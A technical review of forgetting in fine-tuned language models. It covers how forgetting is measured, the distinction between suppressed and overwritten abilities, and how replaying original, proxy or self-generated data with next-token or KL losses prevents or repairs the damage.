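# Replaying Familiar Data to Prevent and Repair Fine-Tuning Damage in Language Models

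## What fine-tuning can damage and what replay is

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical questions or a company's own documents. It usually improves the model on this new data, called the target data. But it can also make the model worse at things it did well before, such as arithmetic or answering in a requested format. Even harmless target data can make a chat model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call these losses forgetting. Replay, one of the oldest remedies, means training the model again on data from an earlier stage of its training, or on similar data, to keep or restore what it learned in that stage.

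### The stages of training

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Each training step takes a batch of text, computes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers often lower it towards zero in the last part of a run, called the annealing phase.

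Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge body of general text, and most of a model's factual knowledge comes from it. Mid-training is a loosely defined term for a shorter stage on more selected text, such as mathematics or code. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. Much of post-training is fine-tuning by the original developer. The fine-tuning that worries most users comes later and is often done by someone else, such as a firm that downloads a finished chat model and trains it on its own files. Such a firm seldom has the data from the earlier stages, which is a large part of why replay is difficult in practice.

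### Measuring forgetting

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data and measure it in the two usual ways. For small models they pretrained themselves, they track the rise in next-token loss on the pretraining text. The pretraining data for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a public chat model, are not available, so they track the fall in its average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks as they fine-tune it on Verilog, a hardware description language.

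These two measures can disagree because loss depends on every probability the model assigns, while a benchmark measures only whether the final answer was right. Loss can rise even when the model has lost no knowledge. Marek and colleagues begin each text with a marker that identifies its source. Without the marker, a model just fine-tuned on Spanish could not tell that an English text was coming, and its loss on English would rise for that reason alone. A skill that seems lost may also only be suppressed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on English and French passages and then fine-tuned it on English only. Within 100 steps it had almost stopped producing French, and its loss on French continuations was rising, but it could still use a French passage to predict an English sentence that followed.

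Benchmark scores can also mislead. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examines individual errors and describes models that answered a multiple-choice question with a number where the test required a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. The grading script marks these answers wrong, even though the model may still have retained the fact.

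Averages hide losses too. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70 afterwards. The drop of ten could mean ten lost answers, or 25 lost and 15 gained. Harmon and colleagues therefore count each question that goes from right to wrong, and subtract the flips that lucky guessing would produce. If accuracy is a before training and b after, on questions with k options, they estimate that share as

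(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b).

The first factor is the share of questions the model got right by luck, and the second is the share it got wrong later. Their product here is 0.067 × 0.30, or about two questions in a hundred, so the correction would reduce a count of 25 lost answers to 23. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among the options, which real models may not do.

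Averaging across whole benchmarks hides losses in the same way. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each, without replay, and tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less. The average would look healthy, but 13 of the 14 models collapsed on at least one benchmark.

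Forgetting in ordinary practice is milder than the older literature would suggest. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 publicly released models with the checkpoints they came from and mostly found low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Models trained narrowly on coding problems did consistently worse. Because these were finished products with different data mixtures, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one component of the data.

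### Why new data changes old answers

A neural network stores each association across many weights, which it also uses for other associations. Training on a new example changes these shared weights, so it can change the model's answers to questions that the new data doesn't cover.

A little algebra makes this precise. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new data, h the gradient of the loss on the old data, and η the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent on the new data changes the weights by −ηg. To a first approximation, the old loss then changes by

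−η (g · h).

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product g · h is positive and the old loss falls too. If they are perpendicular, the old loss barely changes. If they oppose each other, the old loss rises, and fine-tuning does not correct this because its objective contains no term for the old data.

Replay supplies the missing term. If a fraction ρ of each batch is old data (the replay share), the old loss changes by about

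−η [(1 − ρ)(g · h) + ρ |h|²].

The added part always lowers the old loss. It is close to zero while the old behaviour is intact, because a well-trained model has little left to gain on old data, so h is small. It grows as the damage grows. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a modest share of replay could prevent much of the damage.

The evidence for this account in language models is decent. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) ranks old questions by how strongly their gradients oppose those of the new data. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 137 forgotten questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU were in the third with the strongest opposition, and 4 were in the third with the weakest. That result is a correlation, but *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) adds an intervention. Freezing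 the components that two tasks share and then fine-tuning the rest on one task improved performance on the other by 2% to 84% in every combination of model and tasks tested. Model size also seems to matter. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), gradients from unrelated text overlapped with a task's gradient in a model of 20 million parameters (a cosine similarity of 0.10, with wide variation) but were almost perpendicular to it in a model of one billion.

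Replay can only work if some setting of the weights performs well on both the old and the new data. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, far more than usual, and found that it could then improve on Spanish only by getting worse at English. Even a strong penalty for changing its old predictions only shifted the balance between the two languages. Larger models, or those with less pretraining, had enough capacity for both.

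### From rehearsal to experience replay

The earliest relevant experiment was about repair. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small network 100 random associations, then trained it on five new ones until its memory of the old ones had degraded. They then retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the associations they left out improved almost as much as those they rehearsed, even when they rehearsed just ten. Their explanation is again that the items share weights, so rehearsing a few old items pushes all the weights back towards their former values. For a simple linear network, they showed that the size of this spillover from one item to another equals the cosine of the angle between the two items' gradients. The repair was designed to be temporary, because it was stored in a second set of fast-changing weights that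 decayed to zero. Their analysis also treats the damage as random noise, and damage from fine-tuning may not be random in that way.

Two years later Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the damage could be. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. A network learned the 17 sums that involve adding one to a single digit, then trained on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five passes over the new sums, accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten passes and zero after 15. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reports the same rapid loss of well-learned items in other networks.

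The obvious response was to mix some old items in with the new, which psychologists called rehearsal. French reports that every method of choosing the old items reduced the forgetting. Rehearsal requires the old items, but in 1995 Anthony Robins introduced a method that doesn't, called pseudorehearsal. He fed the trained network random inputs, recorded its outputs, and mixed those input-output pairs with the new data. The pairs are meaningless in themselves, but they sample the function the network had learned. They protected old knowledge, though less well than the original items did.

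Researchers revived the idea for deep networks under the name experience replay. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, cycling through them one at a time. Their method, CLEAR, stored past experience and drew half of the training data from it. It also penalised the KL divergence between the agent's old and current action probabilities, which measures how far the two differ. Because replay ran throughout training, the experiment tested prevention rather than repair.

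| Training | Exploring | Collecting | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One at a time, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| One at a time, half replay (CLEAR) | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the penalties for drifting from past outputs | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

The scores are averages over the whole run. Training on all three tasks at once worked about as well as giving each its own network, so the tasks were compatible and the damage came from the order of training. Replay closed most of the gap. Training only on stored experience did worse on the keys-and-doors task, where it slowed early learning.

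### Stored examples and fresh samples

CLEAR relies on a buffer, a fixed store of old examples that training revisits. The alternative is to draw fresh samples from the old distribution, which is easy with a simulator because it can run the old task again. Rolnick and colleagues note that many reinforcement-learning projects avoid forgetting this way, using a lot of compute, and that a robot in the physical world often cannot do this.

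A replay buffer is finite, so a model may fit the examples in it while drifting on everything they don't represent. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), the protection depends on what the stored or generated experience preserves. The danger can be smaller than it sounds, since CLEAR scored nearly the same with its buffer cut to 5 million entries.

Language models blur the distinction because they can generate text like their training data. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. With ordinary training, the model completely forgot each earlier task. In the replay version, they stored no examples. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled old problems from it, and this eliminated the forgetting. This is Robins's idea with realistic inputs instead of random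 ones. The copy must be made before the damage, because a model that has lost a skill will produce poor examples of it.

### Three places to put the old data

A firm might fine-tune a chat model on its manuals, contracts and support tickets. It wants the model to learn about its products and still be able to do arithmetic, write clear English and follow instructions. The firm has a collection of general text and conversations to replay, and must decide when to use this data.

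The company can mix old examples from the general collection with its own throughout fine-tuning. With a replay share of 10%, every batch of 100 examples holds 90 from the company and 10 from the general collection. This counts as prevention because the old examples counteract harmful changes from the first training step onward.

The firm can also concentrate the general data in the annealing phase. The model trains mostly or entirely on company documents at first, and the firm adds the general data as the learning rate falls towards zero. Some damage will probably have occurred by then, and the general data may undo part of it. But it would be a stretch to call this repair, because the firm planned it before the run began and the run never produces a damaged model that someone then has to fix.

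Or the firm may fine-tune on company documents alone, discover in testing that the model has become bad at arithmetic, and start a separate round of training on general data. Of these placements, only this one is repair in the strict sense. The company documents are now the old data, and training on general text can erase what the model learned from them by the same mechanism that caused the first loss. A repair experiment therefore has to report both how much of the lost skill came back and how much of the new knowledge survived. Abro and Tahir, who repair models by editing the weights without replay, point out that a naive recovery score would reward a method for moving the model back towards its original state. The firm could do that without any repair method by going back to the original model.

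Prevention and repair also start from different weights. Mixed replay has to keep a working model close to its original state, while a repair stage has to restore the model from whatever state fine-tuning left it in. A replay share that is large enough for prevention may therefore be too small for repair, or larger than necessary.

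## Whether a lost ability is hidden or overwritten

How much old data a repair needs depends on what fine-tuning did to the ability. Fine-tuning may have suppressed the ability, so that the weights still hold the necessary information but the model no longer uses it, or it may have overwritten that information. Suppose a model knew 10,000 facts about a company's customers and now gets nearly all of them wrong. If the facts are only suppressed, retraining on a few hundred of them might bring back the rest too. If they are overwritten, retraining restores only those few hundred, and the company has to teach the model the others again. Damage can also be a mixture of both.

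### The relearning test

A low benchmark score doesn't show whether an ability is hidden or overwritten. The usual way to tell is to retrain the damaged model briefly and measure how fast the ability returns. If a few updates (training steps) restore far more than they could have taught a model from nothing, the ability was hidden. Hinton and Plaut reported a version of this result in 1987, when their network recovered associations it had not rehearsed.

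It is hard to know what the retraining updates could have taught a model from scratch. An experimenter can give the same updates to a model that never had the ability, or test the damaged model on items that the retraining data cannot reveal. Invented facts suit the second test well because a model can't infer one fictional person's birthday from another's.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the damaged model on half of the old questions for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when they retrained it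 at step 150, and 96% when they did so at the end of the new training. They called this recoverable loss spurious forgetting. The recovery scores used a stricter measure, which required the whole answer to match, while the 10% figure counted only the first token.

This is good evidence that the facts survived, but half of the old questions is a lot of data, so the result doesn't show how small a repair set could be. The study's prevention results are more suggestive. Without replay, the model ended at 11% on the old questions. When Zheng and colleagues replayed 20% of the old data during the new training, it ended at 77%, so most of the facts it still answered correctly had not been replayed. Replaying 50% raised the score only to 81%.

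Changing the prompt can also uncover a suppressed ability, without retraining. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found this in 2023, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their result as a precursor of its own.

### A shared shift and a slow erosion

Palit and colleagues explain how a model can stop recalling thousands of facts at once while still storing them. They also used fictional people, and split the possible hometowns and employers into two halves. One group the model had already learned about, A, had hometowns and employers from the first half, while all the new people had theirs from the second. Fine-tuning on the new people made recall of A collapse. Recall then partly returned without any replay as the model learned the new facts, before slowly declining.

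Their simplest model of this represents each question by a vector

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e,

where μ is a direction that all questions share, e is specific to one question, and α sets how much they share. The specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so any two questions overlap by about α. Each training step on the new facts therefore moves the internal state of every old fact by roughly

−η α δ,

where η is again the learning rate and δ is the average error gradient on the new facts. Nothing in this expression depends on which old fact it is. The model has learned to favour the second half of the answers for everybody, but an old person's true hometown mostly still ranks first among the hometowns in the first half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from a transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

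That decline comes from the small overlaps that the approximation ignores, which accumulate and push each old fact in a different direction. This would explain why repair can take few old examples at first and many later. A handful is probably enough to correct a shift that all the facts share, but not thousands of separate errors.

The shift doesn't always reverse by itself. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, on two kinds of new facts. The model's old knowledge collapsed and recovered as before when the new facts were about invented people, but it kept declining when they were about real products and their manufacturers. Even so, removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

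Luo and colleagues found a similar split in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. When they fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of the grammar's rules, the models soon stopped producing the other rules, but lost the ability to interpret them in context only after orders of magnitude more steps. The two losses also depend differently on the learning rate η. Suppression progresses steadily, covering a distance proportional to ηt in t steps, so the time it takes grows as 1/η. The loss of interpretation behaves like a random walk, covering a distance proportional to η√t, so its time grows as 1/η². With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and the loss of interpretation takes a hundred times as many. If learning the target data also takes ten times as many steps, the model ends the run only about a third as far towards losing interpretation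 as it would at the original rate.

A hidden ability can still be hard to restore, however. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) tested prevention by training image classifiers on a sequence of tasks with replay buffers of different sizes. Even with a small buffer, a new linear classifier trained on the network's internal features could still separate the old classes. Keeping the network's own answers correct took far larger buffers, and its accuracy matched the new classifier's only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. With few stored examples, many boundaries between two classes fit all of them perfectly, but most of those boundaries are wrong for images outside the buffer. A language model that has only stopped using a familiar way of answering may be easier to repair, but this would need to be tested.

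### A reasoning skill that five updates restored

The most thorough recent case, in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026), concerns mathematical reasoning. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a public nine-billion-parameter model, on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that is trained while the original weights stay fixed. Every version of the model received 140 updates of 32 examples. One version, called "drilled" here, saw 579 solutions about eight times each, while the "once-trained" version saw 4,480 solutions once each. A third version saw the drilled version's 579 problems just as often, but with a new correct solution nearly every time.

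Sheikh then continued training the same adapter on data that had little to do with mathematics. The realistic stage was one epoch of everyday instructions. Two harsher stages ran for only 20 updates but at three times the learning rate, one on the same kind of instructions and one on puzzles whose target answers contained no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of 221 competition problems each version solved when it was required to reason before answering.

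| Reasoning training | Before later training | One epoch of instructions | Harsher, instructions | Harsher, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| 579 problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The scores before the later training did not show that the drilled version was fragile. The version trained on new solutions to the same few problems lost nothing, so the fragility came from repeating the same texts.

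At first, the model seemed to have lost the ability. The damaged model often stopped after a few lines, so Sheikh appended the word "Wait" whenever it ended too soon. This recovered 41% of the drop from the once-trained version after the harsher instruction stage and 6.5% after the bare-answer stage. Sheikh had decided in advance that recovering less than half would count as lost ability.

Then came the relearning test. Sheikh retrained the damaged model on correct solutions to problems that no version had seen, and measured the share of the gap that closed after k updates:

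R = (accuracy after k updates − damaged accuracy) / (once-trained accuracy − damaged accuracy).

After the harsher instruction stage, one update raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five raised it to 93.9% (R = 0.98). After the bare-answer stage, five updates raised it from 22.5% to 92.8% (R = 0.97). The once-trained version's accuracy barely changed under the same retraining. Sheikh also retrained the model on reasoned answers to general chat requests, which contained almost no mathematics, and 20 updates closed the gap just as well, so it is very unlikely that the model was learning mathematics again from scratch. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is gone.

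This repair took 160 examples, but it was a favourable case. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems, and the later training had changed only the adapter, not the model's original weights. The relearning scores cover only mathematics, so they don't show how much of the later training survived the repair.

Sheikh also tested replay as prevention by replacing two of the 32 examples in each batch (6.25%) with the drilled version's own old solutions. The gentler stage consisted of 60 updates on instructions at the original learning rate. Without replay, the drilled version lost 13.1 points more in this stage than the once-trained version. With replay, the difference was 1.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. The same share of replay helped less in the harsher stages. It left the drilled version's accuracy at 91.5% instead of 59.3% after the harsher instruction stage,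 reducing its loss by 89%, and at 55.8% instead of 22.5% after the bare-answer stage, reducing its loss by 46%.

The bare-answer stage allows a rough comparison of prevention with repair. Replay used 40 old examples over its 20 updates and left the model at 55.8%. Repair afterwards reached 51.0% with 32 examples and 79.5% with 64. The comparison is unfair because the repair used new solutions and a lower learning rate, but it gives no sign that waiting greatly increased the number of examples needed to restore the old skill.

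The adapter probably made the damage worse. It changes each weight matrix by the product of two smaller matrices, UV. A small update changes that product by about U ΔV + ΔU V, so an update moves the weights further when U and V are already large. Drilling had roughly doubled the size of U, and five updates of the harsher instruction stage moved the drilled weights 2.4 times as far as the once-trained ones. When Sheikh merged the drilled adapter into the original weights and trained a new one, an epoch of instruction training did no harm. But the drilled version still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained one in the harsher instruction stage, so the adapter is not the whole explanation.

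The size of the effect is also unpredictable. With different sets of drilled problems, the extra loss in the harsher instruction stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. The pattern did not carry over to a skill the base model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited length. For that skill, repetition mainly reduced how much the model learned, and the harsher instruction stage wiped out the skill in every version. Sheikh ran the relearning test only on the mathematics problems, so nobody knows whether the multiplication skill was suppressed or overwritten.

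### When the model has no room for both

In the opposite case, a network cannot hold the old and the new material at once. Marek and colleagues could not teach a 6-million-parameter model Spanish without damaging its English. That model had been pretrained on about 17,000 tokens of text per parameter. A model of the same size pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient use of a fixed computing budget, improved on Spanish without getting worse at English.

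Marek and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty that kept the models close to their old predictions. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty protected the English, but the heavily pretrained models failed to reach the Spanish target even after 100 epochs. The experiment tested prevention, but the same tradeoff applies to repair. A repair stage could restore the English in these heavily pretrained models only by giving up some of the Spanish.

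Marek and colleagues attribute the trade-off to limited storage, and cite a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That range combines two measurements. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on fictional biographies and calculated the fewest bits a model would need to store the facts at the accuracy it reached. They found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only help compress them by memorizing them. They measured how many fewer bits the data took to encode with the model's help than without it, and increased the amount of data until this saving stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

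The figure depends on the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter on random labels.

An example shows what such a limit means. A random choice among n options carries log₂ n bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 (16.0 bits), a birth city one of 200 (7.6), a university one of 300 (8.2), a major one of 100 (6.6) and an employer one of 263 (8.0). The pronoun adds one bit, for a total of about 48. Recording which of 160 million possible names occur takes roughly another 11 bits per person, bringing the total to about 59.

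At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 6 million parameters can store 12 million bits, enough for facts about roughly 200,000 people at 60 bits each. At 4 bits per parameter, it can store facts about roughly 400,000. If the model is full at 200,000 people and is fine-tuned on 20,000 more, it must overwrite about 20,000 people's worth of old information, whatever data is replayed. If it had learned only 50,000 people beforehand, they would take up about 3 million bits, leaving plenty of room for the new ones.

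Ordinary text is less simple than this, because much of it follows patterns that a model can learn once and reuse. Morris and colleagues found that models that run out of capacity start to replace memorised examples with such patterns. Marek and colleagues also inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring the stored bits, and most of their models had at most 46 million parameters. Very long pretraining may also make a model harder to fine-tune for other reasons.

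Lack of storage is an unlikely explanation for damage from a short fine-tuning run on a large model. Sheikh's harsher instruction stage used 640 examples. Even at a generous 10,000 bits each, they would add 6.4 million bits to a model that can hold at least 18 billion by the 2-bit estimate. Overwriting for lack of room is more plausible when someone trains a small model on a lot of new text after very long pretraining. Marek and colleagues note that, to keep running costs low, developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

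## What is replayed and what the training loss asks for

If a model has room for both old and new material, how much of the old it keeps depends largely on which text the developer replays and which loss they compute on it. These choices interact, so the same public text can protect a model under one loss and harm it under another. Almost all the evidence comes from prevention experiments.

### The combined loss

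Fine-tuning with replay minimises a sum,

L = L_new + λ L_replay,

where L_new is the next-token loss on the target data, L_replay is a loss on the replayed text, and λ sets how much the second one counts. This weight does much the same job as the replay share. If a share ρ of every batch is old text and the developer averages the next-token loss over the whole batch, the old text gets weight ρ and the new text 1 − ρ, which amounts to λ = ρ/(1 − ρ). A replay share of 10% therefore corresponds to λ = 0.11, and a share of 50% to λ = 1. With separate batches for old and new text, the developer can set the amount of replay and its weight independently. A small replay batch can then carry most of the weight.

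The simplest choice for L_replay is the next-token loss again, which means ordinary training on the old text. The alternative is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, run both models on the replayed text, and penalise the KL divergence between their predictions at each position:

D = Σ p_old(v) log [p_old(v) / p_new(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is distillation with the model's own earlier version as the teacher. The next-token loss takes the right answer from the replayed text. Under the KL loss the text supplies only the contexts, and the old model supplies the answers. (Computing a similar loss on text that the new model writes during training gives on-policy distillation, which is mainly of interest for repair.)

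### What each loss does to three words

A language model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For both the KL loss and the next-token loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is the model's current probabilities minus the target probabilities. The KL loss uses the old model's probabilities as its target. The next-token loss uses a target of 1 for the token that comes next in the text and 0 for all others.

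Suppose only three words in the vocabulary could follow "The weather today is", and fine-tuning has made the model give "wet" far too high a probability. Training raises scores with negative gradients and lowers those with positive gradients.

| | sunny | cold | wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned model's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| KL gradient | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
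| Next-token gradient if the text says "sunny" | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Next-token gradient if the text says "cold" | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Next-token gradient if the text says "wet" | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The KL gradient reverses the drift by raising "sunny", lowering "wet" and leaving "cold" alone. The next-token gradient depends on which word comes next, and if that word is "wet", training pushes the model further in the wrong direction. But if the old model wrote the text, the next word is "sunny" 60% of the time, "cold" 30% and "wet" 10%. The average of the last three rows, weighted by those frequencies, is (−0.4, 0, 0.4), the same as the KL gradient. The two losses therefore have the same expected gradient on self-generated text, and Marek and colleagues show that this holds for whole sequences as well as single tokens.

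The two losses differ in noise. If fine-tuning hasn't changed the model, the KL gradient is zero, but the next-token gradient is zero only on average, so individual samples still change the scores. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) calculate in *InstructReplay* that the expected squared length of this next-token gradient is 1 − Σ p_old(v)², or 0.54 in the example. It is close to zero where the old model was nearly certain of the next token, and larger where several tokens were plausible. Averaging over n independent positions reduces the gradient's typical length by a factor of √n, so the noise should matter most with small batches.

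Text by another author adds an error that averaging can't remove. Suppose a public corpus continues the same sentence with "sunny", "cold" and "wet" in proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average next-token gradient is then p_new − p_corpus, which splits into two parts:

(p_new − p_old) + (p_old − p_corpus).

The first part is the KL gradient, and the second is the mismatch between the old model and the corpus. For the drifted model in the table, the total is (−0.3, 0, 0.3), so replay still pulls it most of the way back. For a model that hasn't drifted, the total is (0.1, 0, −0.1), so replay moves it away from its old predictions. Next-token training on borrowed text should therefore help a model that has drifted far and harm one that has barely changed. The KL loss has no mismatch term because its target is the old model's prediction, regardless of who wrote the text.

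### Original data

Usually only a model's developer can replay its original training data, because companies keep this data private for commercial, licensing and privacy reasons. Others can replay original data only if they choose one of the few models whose training data is public.

Marek and colleagues could use original data because they had trained their own model, with 205 million parameters, on 30 billion tokens of general web text. They fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical web text, for several passes, until it stopped improving. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but raised its loss on the general text. Adding original web text to the training, with a strong replay weight (λ = 10), prevented most of the rise. The KL loss protected the model best, but the next-token loss was only slightly worse. Text sampled from the model worked about as well as the original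 data. A LoRA adapter without replay learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more, so training only a small number of weights does not remove the need for replay.

Even the original pretraining text contains little of what made the model an assistant, because it comes from before post-training. Post-training also slightly changes how the model predicts that text, so the mismatch term is no longer zero. Next-token replay could therefore pull the model back towards its behaviour before post-training.

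One answer is to replay data from several stages and add text from the finished model. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, documents such a recipe for a model with 120 billion parameters. Locai Labs, a British company, built Jupiter-N by fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with public training data, on Welsh, British culture and the use of a computer terminal. The mixture included three sets of replay data:

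- 15,000 instruction-following examples from Nemotron's original post-training data;
- 8,200 conversations in which the unmodified model answered prompts from a public collection, sometimes with step-by-step reasoning and sometimes without;
- about 2,060 longer pieces of reasoning by the unmodified model.

Together these sets make up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal examples are so long. Training used a LoRA adapter and the ordinary next-token loss on the assistant's side of each conversation. The score on a terminal benchmark rose from 43.6% to 52.7%, and accuracy on 50 Welsh science questions rose from 54% to 72%. The grade-school mathematics score stayed level (93.6% before, 94.0% after), and instruction following held steady or improved.

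That is a good outcome, but Drayson doesn't report a 120-billion-parameter run without replay, so we can't tell how much of it is due to replay. Trials on a related 4-billion-parameter model had mixed results. Fine-tuning lowered its instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1% without generated replay, but only to 88.2% with it. Its mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. The generated examples covered chat and instruction following, which may be why they didn't protect mathematics. Other training settings also changed between these runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay either.

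### Proxy data

When a model's original pretraining data is unavailable, developers can replay a public corpus instead, but the risk is that it may not match the original. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog code and, as a substitute for Llama's own pretraining data, replayed text from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Replaying this text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay, but replaying it with the KL loss removed almost all of the forgetting.

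Their explanation is that the next-token loss forced the model to learn the OLMo text as a second new domain in addition to Verilog, while the KL loss only required it to keep its existing predictions on that text. We would expect this from the mismatch term, though the experiment covers only one small chat model and one proxy corpus.

Yet next-token replay of proxy data can work. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters on Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each adapter learned one of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, from 1,000 examples. They replayed OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with the next-token loss.

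They also tried a KL penalty, but their formula applies it to the new examples, whereas Marek and colleagues apply theirs to the replayed text. It also runs in the opposite direction, Σ p_new(v) log [p_new(v) / p_old(v)], which mainly penalises the new model for favouring tokens that had low probability under the old model. Each cell in the table gives the average drop across six general benchmarks, in points, followed by the gain on the new task. Both are averaged over the four model sizes.

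| Replayed examples per new example | No KL penalty | KL weight 0.001 | KL weight 0.01 | KL weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| 1 (replay share 50%) | 5.4 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.2 / 0.4 |
| 7 (replay share 87.5%) | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

Without protection, the largest model lost 20.9 points and ended below the smallest model's starting score. Replaying one web page for each new example removed about two thirds of the average drop and barely hurt performance on the new task. Replaying seven times as much barely helped further. That would make sense if the remaining drop came from the mismatch, which more of the same text can't correct, but Riemer and colleagues didn't test this.

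Replay worked best with a light KL penalty. With one replayed example per new example and a KL weight of 0.001, the average drop shrank to 2.8 points and the models learned the new task as well as before. A weight of 0.01 removed the rest of the forgetting but also about 40% of the gain on the new task. With an adapter, the penalty doesn't require storing a second copy of the model, because switching the adapter off gives the old model.

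Next-token replay of public text increased forgetting in one study and cut it by two thirds in another. Based on the algebra, one possible explanation is that the Qwen models had drifted so far that even an imperfect pull back towards ordinary text helped, while Llama may have drifted less or fitted its proxy data less well. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in models, data and training method. A KL loss, alone or alongside the next-token loss, is the safer choice with proxy data.

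Proxy data can also mislead developers who use them to monitor forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed Nvidia's pretraining data while training models further on legal or German text. These data were original for Nvidia's Nemotron model but a proxy for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Before further training, the Nemotron model had a loss of 0.81 to 0.90 on Nvidia's data, compared with about 1.02 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

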